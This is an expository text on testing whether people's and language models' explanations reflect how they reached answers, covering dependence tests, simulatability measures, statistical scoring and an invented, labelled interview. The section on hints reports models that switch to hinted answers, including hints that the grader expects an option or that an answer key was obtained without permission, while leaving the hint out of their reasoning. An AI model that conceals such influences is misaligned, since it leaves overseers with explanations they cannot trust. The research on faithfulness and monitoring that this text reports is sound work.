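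More questioning doesn't necessarily reveal what produced an answer. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. Many solved the problem by swinging one of them, soon after Maier set a cord moving as if by accident. Under persistent questioning, just under a third of them mentioned this hint. But when Maier gave some people a useless hint first, they all said it had helped and denied that the moving cord had. Those who named the right hint may therefore have been guessing too.

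Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that people often report correctly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, which reviews the dispute, quotes Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's more optimistic 1984 view that verbal reports are "a rich source of data". A reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's related experiment found that people did have some access to their reasons. The dispute is mostly about how often people get their reasons right, but an interviewer only needs to know that a sincere, sensible reason can be the wrong one.

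In 1975, Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans found a way to detect when the reason people give for an answer didn't produce it. They used a puzzle about cards that have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Four cards show B, L, 3 and 7, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." To test the rule, you have to turn over the B and the 7, because only a B without a 3 would break it. Most people choose the B and the 3, the cards named in the rule. If the rule is instead "If there is a B on one side, there is not a 3 on the other", the B and the 3 are the right choice. People chose them again, and this time correctly explained that they were looking for a card that would break the rule. But under the original rule, they had said they were trying to confirm it. If looking for a card that would break the rule had produced their choice, it should also have led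 them to the 7 under the original rule, where they chose the 3.

Physics students show a similar pattern. Kryjevskaia, Heron and Heckler (2021) describe a question about a box that stays at rest while someone pulls it sideways with a force of 30 newtons. Students correctly reason that the friction must also be 30 newtons, since the forces balance. The next question has two identical boxes on surfaces of different roughness. Both stay at rest under equal pulls, so the friction on them is equal too. But many students drop the argument they have just used and say that there is more friction on the rougher surface. (Roughness raises the maximum possible friction, which neither box has exceeded.)

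Experiments with sequences of questions like these suggest that students often form a first impression and then look for an argument to support it. They use their correct ideas to defend the answer they expect but don't use the same ideas to reject a wrong one. Still, according to *Autonomous or analytical*, a conference talk on the two-box question, researchers struggle to tell whether a student never analysed the problem or analysed it poorly.

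### The dependence test

If a principle produced an answer, changing something the principle depends on should change the answer in the way it predicts, and changing anything else should make no difference. With a language model, an interviewer can test this as follows:

1. Ask the question, ask for the reason, and write down the principle the model cites and its conditions.
2. List the features of the situation that matter according to the principle, and some that don't. Include features that would matter if the answer had come from a likely shortcut.
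3. Write a new version of the question for each feature, changing nothing else, and note the answer that the principle predicts.
4. Put each version to several fresh copies of the model, without showing them the explanation. Repeat the original question as well, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
5. Compare the answers with the predictions.

The copies must answer without the explanation, because a model given the explanation may follow it to stay consistent. The test would then show only that the explanation can produce the new answers, not whether its content produced the original one. Each copy also needs the same opportunity to reason before answering as the original model had.

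*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. It chose to drive straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Its answer seems to have depended on whether the pedestrians were men or women, which is irrelevant to the principle it had cited. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The models answered each version only once, so chance could explain one reversal. Repeating both versions would show how likely that is.

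The following physics example, including the model's answer, is invented. A 6 kg box stands on a floor, and the coefficient of friction, which measures how strongly the surfaces grip each other, is 0.5 while the box is at rest. Someone pulls the box sideways with a force of 30 newtons, which is just too little to move it. A model's answer is that the friction is 30 newtons, because the box isn't accelerating and so the friction must balance the pull. But multiplying the coefficient by the box's weight also gives 30. If gravity is 10 newtons per kilogram, the box weighs 60 newtons, and 0.5 × 60 = 30. This calculation gives the most friction the floor could provide, which happens here to equal the actual friction.

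| Change to the question | Predicted by balancing forces | Predicted by multiplying | Answers from 20 fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 N | 30 N | 30 N (20 copies) |
| Pull of 20 N | 20 N | 30 N | 20 N (8), 30 N (12) |
| Coefficient of 0.8 | 30 N | 48 N | 30 N (7), 48 N (13) |
| 9 kg box | 30 N | 45 N | 30 N (9), 45 N (11) |
| Oak floor instead of pine, same coefficient | 30 N | 30 N | 30 N (20) |

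All 20 copies answer the original question correctly, but in the three versions where the methods disagree, 36 of the 60 answers come from multiplying. Multiplying probably produced many of the original answers too, whatever principle the model cited. Changing the floor adds little, since it would only catch a model that reacted to the type of wood.

The interviewer compares the answers with the model's explanation, not with the correct physics, so someone who is wrong about the physics can pass. If someone cites the pressure rule for the pump and then wrongly expects the air to get hotter in the water bath, they have probably told the truth about how they reached their first answer.

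### Predicting answers from an explanation

Researchers have turned the same idea into a measurement. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, defined counterfactual simulatability as how well an explanation allows people to infer a model's answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation is precise if the model does say this, even though penguins can't fly. In symbols,

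$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x') = o(x')\,],$$

where C\* is the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) is the answer a reader expects and o(x′) is the answer the model gives. The term after the sum counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of them, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Questions on which it implies nothing don't count, so a very narrow explanation can be precise without being much use. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured generality, which is higher when the questions in C\* are more varied.

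In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%, which is not high, since a coin toss would match half the time. When the researchers made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure does detect bad explanations. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), so an explanation that sounds right is no more likely to be a good guide to what the model will do next.

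A weakness of precision is that readers might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues corrected for this by having other models make predictions both with and without the explanation:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where A is the share of correct predictions. If it rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has supplied 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 30%. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

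This is good evidence that explanations contain information about how models behave, but it doesn't show that the models observed their own reasoning. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gains fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. So the unrelated model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, much as students who had not read the Updike passage could predict what its readers would say. The remaining difference appeared in all five families of models, which suggests that models do have some extra information about themselves. The unrelated model's explanation may also describe the process correctly, since models that learned from similar texts may reason alike.

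Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that people and judge models predicted a model's answers better when they saw its explanations, whether the model wrote them before or after answering. Neither kind was clearly better, though reasoning written before the answer might be expected to be a better guide. The explanations improved a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger judge's by about 15. The size of the benefit also depended on how the researchers had altered the questions.

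*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a second paper by the same researchers that year, had three small open models answer questions about a passage, then tested whether GPT-5-mini could predict their answers to another question about the same passage. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while seeing explanations written after the answers raised it by only about 3 to 4. But much of the benefit seems to have come from information about the passage. In one example, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one, which told GPT-5-mini that a question about when the Eastern office was founded had no answer. A careful reader could have pointed this out without knowing anything about the model. One model's reasoning also raised accuracy by 18 points when GPT-5-mini was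 predicting the other two models' answers, compared with 24 points for that model's own.

These measurements mostly involve short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends precision to longer texts by checking whether the model's output is among those a reader would expect from the explanation. An explanation that rules out very little would pass easily, so the paper counts only cases in which the explanation narrows the possibilities considerably. None of this work has produced a general rate. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the result depends heavily on the model and the task, so an interviewer interested in physics explanations has to test them directly.

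### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can also try to influence a model's answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions the influence. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again in a new conversation with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer changes to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and an explanation that leaves it out is at best incomplete.

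Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They arranged for the positions of the right answers to follow a pattern, or said that an authority favoured a particular answer. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the influence. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was, if anything, longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

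Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open models, which changed their answers to match the hint in 10,276 cases. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, Young found that the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and it also varied with the type of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged after changing the answer |
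|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 54% |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 78% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

The two influences that models were least likely to report are also the most likely to arise in an interview, where a model can see its earlier answers and may pick up on what the interviewer seems to believe.

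The rates depend on the method. A different way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 83% instead of 70%, and moved one model from seventh place to first. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on where researchers look. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answer. The question asked it only to select an option, which may explain the omission, but someone who saw only the answer would not have learned about the hint.

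Commercial models have shown the same behaviour on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini followed wrong hints 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. The influence of correct hints may be even harder to detect. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An interviewer who hears a correct answer with a good derivation would have no reason to suspect that the model took the answer from something in the question.

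Mayne and colleagues object that this kind of test will stop working as models learn to ignore hints, since a hint that doesn't change the answer leaves no influence for the model to report. That hasn't happened to open models yet. In Young's experiment, the hints still changed an average of 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model. A more lasting limitation is that the test covers only the influence the researchers planted. A model that mentions the professor may still leave out everything else that affected its answer.

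### Explanations that convince

Models can also explain their mistakes persuasively without being any better at avoiding them. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) used three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. Six models had to match the answers to the writers. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, but reported 88% confidence on average. It attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an older writer in 38 of 42 attempts.

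Lee then told the models who had written what and asked what had led to their choices. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Claude Fable 5, which had been right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, did so in 18 of 96. DeepSeek V4 had more mistakes to explain, but that can't be the whole reason. Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o also did about as badly as guessing, yet Grok 4.5 referred to stereotypes in only 5 of 113 explanations and GPT-4o in only 2 of 114.

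Lee concludes that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as a report of the process behind the judgment. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the model best at describing the mistake was no better at avoiding it. The description may well be correct, since taking formal writing for a sign of age would explain most of the errors. A dependence test could check this by rewriting the 17-year-old's answer in casual language and seeing whether the models then attribute it to a younger writer. The experiment used only three texts and had no human comparison, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well models judge age in general.

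Readers aren't good at telling which explanations reflect how a model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. They saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation, and judged whether the answer was right.

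| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

People rated how helpful each text was for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest rating to the one-sided argument, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written after seeing the answer. They gave the lowest to the reasoning R1 had written while working towards the answer. R1's reasoning may not be a full account of how it reached the answer, but V3's argument could not have played any part in producing it.

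Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures support this only weakly. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the rise from 54% to 58% amounts to four judgments, and seeing the full reasoning made no difference to how many wrong answers people accepted. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Arguments for and against look the most promising because they reduced that share the most, to 41%, though groups of 25 people are too small to confirm this.

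### Different processes that give the same answers

A model that fails a dependence test has probably left something out of its explanation. A pass is harder to interpret, partly because the model may have used a different method for the original question than for the altered ones. The physics teacher who remembered a hot bicycle pump would pass easily by using the first law to work out the altered cases. Similarly, a model may remember the answer to the two-puck problem but derive the answers to new versions. The interviewer can reduce this risk by starting from a question the model is unlikely to have seen, so that it has to work out the original answer too.

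Another process may also give the same answers as the cited principle on every case the interviewer tries. In the friction example, a model that repeated the size of the pull would match one that balanced the forces in all five versions. A stronger pull of 40 newtons would distinguish the two, because the box slides. If the coefficient for sliding is 0.4, the friction is 0.4 × 60 = 24 newtons, while the model that repeats the pull would answer 40 newtons. But the interviewer has to think of that shortcut before choosing a case to expose it, and there may always be other shortcuts.

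Sometimes two processes give the same answers to every question, so no follow-up can tell them apart. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Claude combined an estimate with a last digit, but it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A dependence test would change the digits and compare Claude's answers with the sums predicted by the schoolbook method. They would match, because any correct way of adding gives the same sums.

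Even a mistake might not show which method was used. Someone who forgets to carry the one gets 85, but a model would also get 85 if it found the right last digit and estimated the sum as about 86. A long series of mistakes, if the model makes any, could be more revealing, since forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, while an estimate can be wrong in either direction.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses the assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The paper's objection is that a single model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. Repeating each question many times partly addresses this. The addition example challenges the other half of the assumption, that models making the same predictions must reason in the same way. Repetition can't solve that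 problem, because both methods would give 95 every time. Anthropic's researchers could tell the methods apart only by examining the model's computation, and their tracing captured only part of it.

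## Scoring an interview and stating what it shows

Most interviewers cannot trace the computation inside a model and have only a transcript. Two people reading it may disagree about what the speaker understood, but they are more likely to agree if they decide how to score it beforehand.

### The score sheet and the rubric

The score sheet should have separate entries for whether the first answer was right, whether the stated reason supports it, and how the speaker did on each changed case. In *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) scored answers and derivations separately when they tested 18 models on Olympiad-level physics problems. Grok 4.2 had the highest share of right answers, 33.7% against 28.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude scored slightly higher on the steps of its derivations, 49.6% against 47.6%. That lead is too small to mean much, especially as Claude Opus 4.6 was one of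 the three models that judged the steps. A derivation that goes wrong can also earn credit for its sound early steps. An interviewer mainly needs to know whether the reason establishes the answer, which a mostly true reason can fail to do.

The interviewer should write the rubric, a list of what earns credit, before reading any transcripts, because it is easy to lower the standard to fit a fluent reply. Naming particular statements also helps, because it leaves less to the coder's judgment. For the pump, a coder can check for "says that the piston does work on the air" and "says that little heat has time to escape" more easily than for "explains the first law well".

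Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four physics instructors mark students' solutions to a problem about a stone thrown from the top of a library, using a general rubric for some students' work and a checklist of specific steps for others'. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, the instructors' agreement was 0.88 with the general rubric and 0.94 with the checklist. The difference was much larger for middling solutions, where agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.89. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the 0.28 figure comes from only three solutions and the two rubrics were not tried on the same work. But interviewers most need help scoring middling replies, since scorers rarely disagree much about perfect ones.

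### Two coders and their agreement

Two people should score every reply without knowing which model wrote it or how the other person scored it. A reply's source can be hard to hide. In the physics laboratory study *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2015), the main coder could always tell which group a student belonged to, because one group pasted printouts into their notes and the other submitted spreadsheets. A second coder scored about a tenth of the work from copies that hid the difference. With a model, the interviewer can also remove the original explanation before anyone scores the changed cases, so that a good derivation doesn't lead coders to score a vague prediction too generously.

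The percentage of replies on which the coders agree can be misleading. Suppose each coder passes 90 out of 100 replies. If they handed out passes at random, they would still agree on 82% of them, because both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the share of replies on which the coders agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If these two coders agree on 86 replies, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers often treat values above 0.6 as substantial agreement, but that threshold is a convention.

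It is best to report kappa separately for each kind of judgement. In *Teaching Critical Thinking* it was 0.88 for whether students had identified or interpreted a disagreement between their data and a model, but 0.66 for the quality of their reflective comments. The physics education study *Mathematical Sensemaking as Seeking Coherence between Calculations and Concepts* (2019) reported an average of 0.85 and a minimum of 0.75. Its coders discussed their disagreements after each round and revised the scheme, which is a sensible way to develop a rubric as long as the final agreement is measured on replies that nobody used to revise it.

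### Language models as graders

Coding hundreds of replies is slow, so researchers have tried using language models for it. Savage and Rebello (2025), in *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions*, collected written answers to three questions from 1,131 students at Purdue University. GPT-4o scored each student's claim, the reasoning behind it and the response as a whole. One question compared a bullet bouncing off a steel block with a bullet sticking in a wooden one. One student correctly said that the steel block ends up faster, which would have earned full credit on a multiple-choice test, but thought that momentum was not conserved in the collision with the wood. Momentum is conserved in both collisions, and the steel block gains more because the bullet reverses direction.

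GPT-4o passed 33%, 27% and 45% of the responses to the three questions, and a human grader passed 34%, 30% and 45%. These similar pass rates are weak evidence of agreement, because GPT-4o's cover all the students while the human's cover a sample of 231, and two graders can pass the same share of students without passing the same ones. The kappas, which compare scores response by response, were 0.74, 0.65 and 0.89. With pass rates near 30%, a kappa of 0.65 means that the graders disagreed on roughly one response in seven. The study had only one human grader, so it doesn't measure how often two people would have disagreed.

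Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had a newer model, GPT-5.5, mark 520 handwritten submissions from India's Physics Olympiad programme and a university course. Its total scores followed the official ones closely, and it would have picked the same five students for the national team. But it was too generous with written conceptual reasoning, which matters a great deal for interviews. It gave too many marks for this reasoning, by 13.3% of those available on average, and sometimes gave too much credit for a correct-looking answer with seriously flawed reasoning behind it.

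More explicit instructions and a page-by-page check reduced the excess to 4.3%. In one question, the "correct shape" of a graph was worth half a mark in the rubric, and GPT-5.5 often awarded it to curves that bent the wrong way. After the rubric was changed to describe how each branch had to curve, the model stopped doing this in the cases the researchers had identified. The model's confidence only partly predicted its mistakes. In the team selection papers, it marked 1,724 question parts with high confidence and no request for review, and 87 of those marks differed from the official score by more than one point.

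Model graders can also be misled by a wrong answer key. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, which is a drawback for studying student assessment but makes the results more relevant to interviews with models. The average of the five models' marks was off by 13% of the available marks when they had no solution, 8% when they had the correct one and 32% when the researchers gave them a false one. In five cases, all five models gave no marks to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. If an interviewer's predictions for the changed cases contain a mistake, a model grader is likely to repeat it.

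Yeadon and colleagues' results on essays show that a marker can come close to the average human mark without judging quality well. Five human markers ranked the essays very differently, with an average correlation of 0.05 between their rankings. After seeing some marked examples, the models gave marks within about 3 points of the human average on a 100-point scale, but were no better at telling good essays from bad ones. They had apparently learned what mark an essay usually gets.

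Showing a model a good example can make its scoring worse. When Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4o one perfect solution along with the checklist, it gave an average of between 3 and 6 out of 20, depending on the settings, to a solution that the instructors had scored at about 14.5. So it makes sense to use a model as an additional coder only after checking it against human coders on replies from the same interview, including some with right answers and bad reasons.

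### How much one passed question is worth

A pass on a changed case is good evidence of principled understanding only if people without that understanding usually fail. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{principled})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsupported})}.$$

Multiplying the odds before the question by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose an interviewer thinks a speaker is as likely as not to have principled understanding, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that 90% of principled answerers and 30% of unsupported answerers pass the question (these rates are invented). The ratio for a pass is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. For a failure, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, so the odds fall to 1 to 7, a probability of 0.125.

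| Unsupported answerers who pass (invented) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, the interviewer learns almost nothing from a pass. Passing a question about pulling the piston out quickly would show similarly little about people who rely on the pressure rule, since the rule gives the right answer.

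Doctors use the same calculation for medical tests. The guidelines in *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh et al., 2009) count a ratio between 2 and 5 as a small increase in the likelihood of disease and one above 10 as a large and often conclusive increase. In the paper's example, an eye scan with a ratio of 20 raises the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to only about a third, because the starting odds were so low. An interviewer who reports the ratio lets readers apply it to their own starting odds.

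Interviewers rarely know the pass rates. They can estimate the rate for people who answer without understanding by training a small model on the answers and measuring how often it passes changed versions of the questions, as Kim and colleagues did with competition mathematics. But this gives a rate for memorisers, and people who rely on a shortcut may pass more or less often.

Two passes can be stronger evidence than one. If the ratio is 3 for each of two questions, the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability 0.9. This is valid only if, among people of the same kind, passing one question makes passing the other no more likely. If the second question is the first one reworded, and everyone who passes the first also passes the second, then 90% of principled answerers and 30% of unsupported answerers pass both. The ratio is still 3, so the second pass adds no evidence. Parikh and colleagues multiply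 the ratios for an examination of the optic nerve and a scan of its fibres. Both tests are used to find much the same damage, so their final probability of 98.7% is probably too high.

The same mistake makes test results look too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed 2,500 mathematics questions, which were 250 problems in several languages. Accounting for the relationship between translations of the same problem nearly doubled the margin of error.

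### What 18 passes in 20 can show

If fresh copies of a model pass the same question 18 times out of 20, the model's true pass rate may be lower than 90%. A model with a true pass rate of 70% would do at least this well in about one of every 28 sets of 20 attempts.

The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p̂ is the observed pass rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its ends are

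$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If 18 of 20 answers pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 90 passes in 100, it narrows to about 83% to 94%.

A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is common in reports on language models but works badly with so few trials. It gives a range of 77% to 103% for 18 passes in 20. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

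These intervals cover only the questions that the interviewer asked. A model that passes the water bath question 20 times out of 20 might still fail the one about holding the piston in.

### Verdicts and the evidence for them

"The model understands floating" is too broad a claim for any single interview to support. Narrower verdicts are easier to defend:

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
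| The answer is right | A measurement, a reliable answer key or a proof |
| The stated reason supports the answer | The principle's conditions hold and the answer follows from it |
| The answer is unsupported | The stated reason does not establish the answer, or the speaker cannot uphold it under questioning |
| The speaker can apply the principle in these cases | Repeated passes on new changed cases where the likely shortcuts give different answers |
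| The speaker keeps to sound answers when challenged | The same challenges to right and wrong answers, compared with how often answers change when the question is simply repeated |
| The explanation predicts behaviour in these cases | Better predictions of the speaker's answers with the explanation than without it |

A speaker can earn a verdict near the bottom of the table without earning those above it. For example, someone who cites the pressure rule and follows it everywhere would do this.

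The first verdict doesn't need an interview. If a computer has checked a proof, every step follows from the stated assumptions, whether or not the person or program that produced it could explain it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. In physics, they also have to check that the assumptions fit the situation, since no proof can show that a real pump is insulated.

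The last verdict requires cases close to the original. Mayne and colleagues describe a model's answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because of their weights. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would be a poor test of that explanation, because the prediction depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

Whoever reports the verdict should also say which cases it covers. Mayne and colleagues' encouraging results came from questions with two possible answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended requests, where explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

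### A complete interview, scored

The following interview is invented, including the model's replies and the scores. The question is what happens to the water level in a glass of tap water when a floating ice cube melts.

By Archimedes' principle, a liquid pushes up on an object with a force equal to the weight of the liquid it displaces. A floating object neither rises nor sinks, so it displaces its own weight of liquid. A 120-gram ice cube therefore displaces 120 mL of water. It melts into 120 mL of water, which fills the space the ice displaced, so the level doesn't change.

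This is a well-known puzzle, so a model could easily have memorised "melting ice doesn't change the level". The interviewer chooses four changed cases and works out how much space the cube and its contents take up below the surface before and after melting:

| Changed case | Before | After | Level | Memorised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8 g steel nut is frozen inside the floating cube | 128 mL | 121 mL | Falls | No change |
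| A 4 g wooden bead is frozen inside | 124 mL | 124 mL | No change | No change |
| A thin wire holds the whole cube under water | 131 mL | 120 mL | Falls | No change |
| The cube floats in saturated salt water (1.2 g per mL) | 100 mL | 120 mL | Rises | No change |

The nut sinks at the end and displaces only 1 mL, while the bead floats and still displaces its own weight. The bead tests whether a model wrongly predicts that every change affects the result.

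The rubric gives one point for the first answer and one for each of three parts of the reason: the floating ice displaces its own weight of water, melting doesn't change this weight, and the meltwater fits the space the ice took up below the surface. The three conditions to name are that the ice floats freely, that it contains nothing that will sink, and that the liquid is as dense as the meltwater. A reply to a changed case passes if it gives the right direction and a reason based on displacement.

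The model answers that the level stays the same, which earns the point. Asked what guarantees this, it replies, "The floating ice displaces its own weight of water. It melts into that same weight of water, which exactly fills the space." That earns all three points for the reason. Asked when the result would fail, it replies, "If the ice couldn't float freely, or if something heavy was frozen inside it." This names two of the three conditions but leaves out the liquid.

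The interviewer then puts each changed case to 20 fresh copies. Two coders score the 80 replies without seeing the first conversation. They agree on every reply about the nut, the bead and the wire, but not on this one about the salt water:

> "The level stays essentially the same, although salt water is denser, so there could be a very slight rise."

The first coder passes it because it gives the right direction and the right cause. The second fails it because its main answer is "essentially the same", which is what the memorised rule predicts. The rise is also easy to see, since an extra 20 mL raises the level by half a centimetre in a glass with a cross-section of 40 square centimetres. Both decisions are defensible because the rubric doesn't specify whether a hedged answer counts. Four other copies give answers that are hedged in the same way.

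| Changed case | Passes out of 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steel nut | 18 | 70–97% |
| Wooden bead | 20 | 84–100% |
| Held under water | 19 | 76–99% |
| Salt water, first coder | 17 | 64–95% |
| Salt water, second coder | 12 | 39–78% |

The coders agree on 75 of the 80 replies, or 94%, with a kappa of 0.67. These overall figures don't show that all five disagreements are on the 20 salt water replies, where kappa is only 0.42. Changing the rubric now to favour one coder would be wrong, because the interviewer already knows how each choice would affect the result. It is better to report both scores and, in the next interview, ask how many millilitres the level rises by, so that the answer has to be a number rather than "very slight".

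Finally, the interviewer asks a physicist to predict the model's usual reply to each changed case. Knowing only the model's first answer, she expects correct physics and gets all four right. After reading the explanation, she changes her prediction for salt water to "no change", because the explanation doesn't list the liquid as a condition, and gets only three right. The explanation made her predictions worse, although four cases are far too few to establish a rate.

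The interviewer writes this verdict:

> The answer is right and the stated reason supports it, but the model omitted the condition that the liquid must be as dense as the meltwater. Fresh copies of the model usually applied Archimedes' principle correctly when the cube contained a nut or a bead, or was held under water. In salt water, 12 of 20 replies were correct, or 17 if hedged answers count. The explanation did not help a physicist predict the replies. We did not test whether the model used the principle to reach its first answer, or whether it would keep to that answer if challenged.
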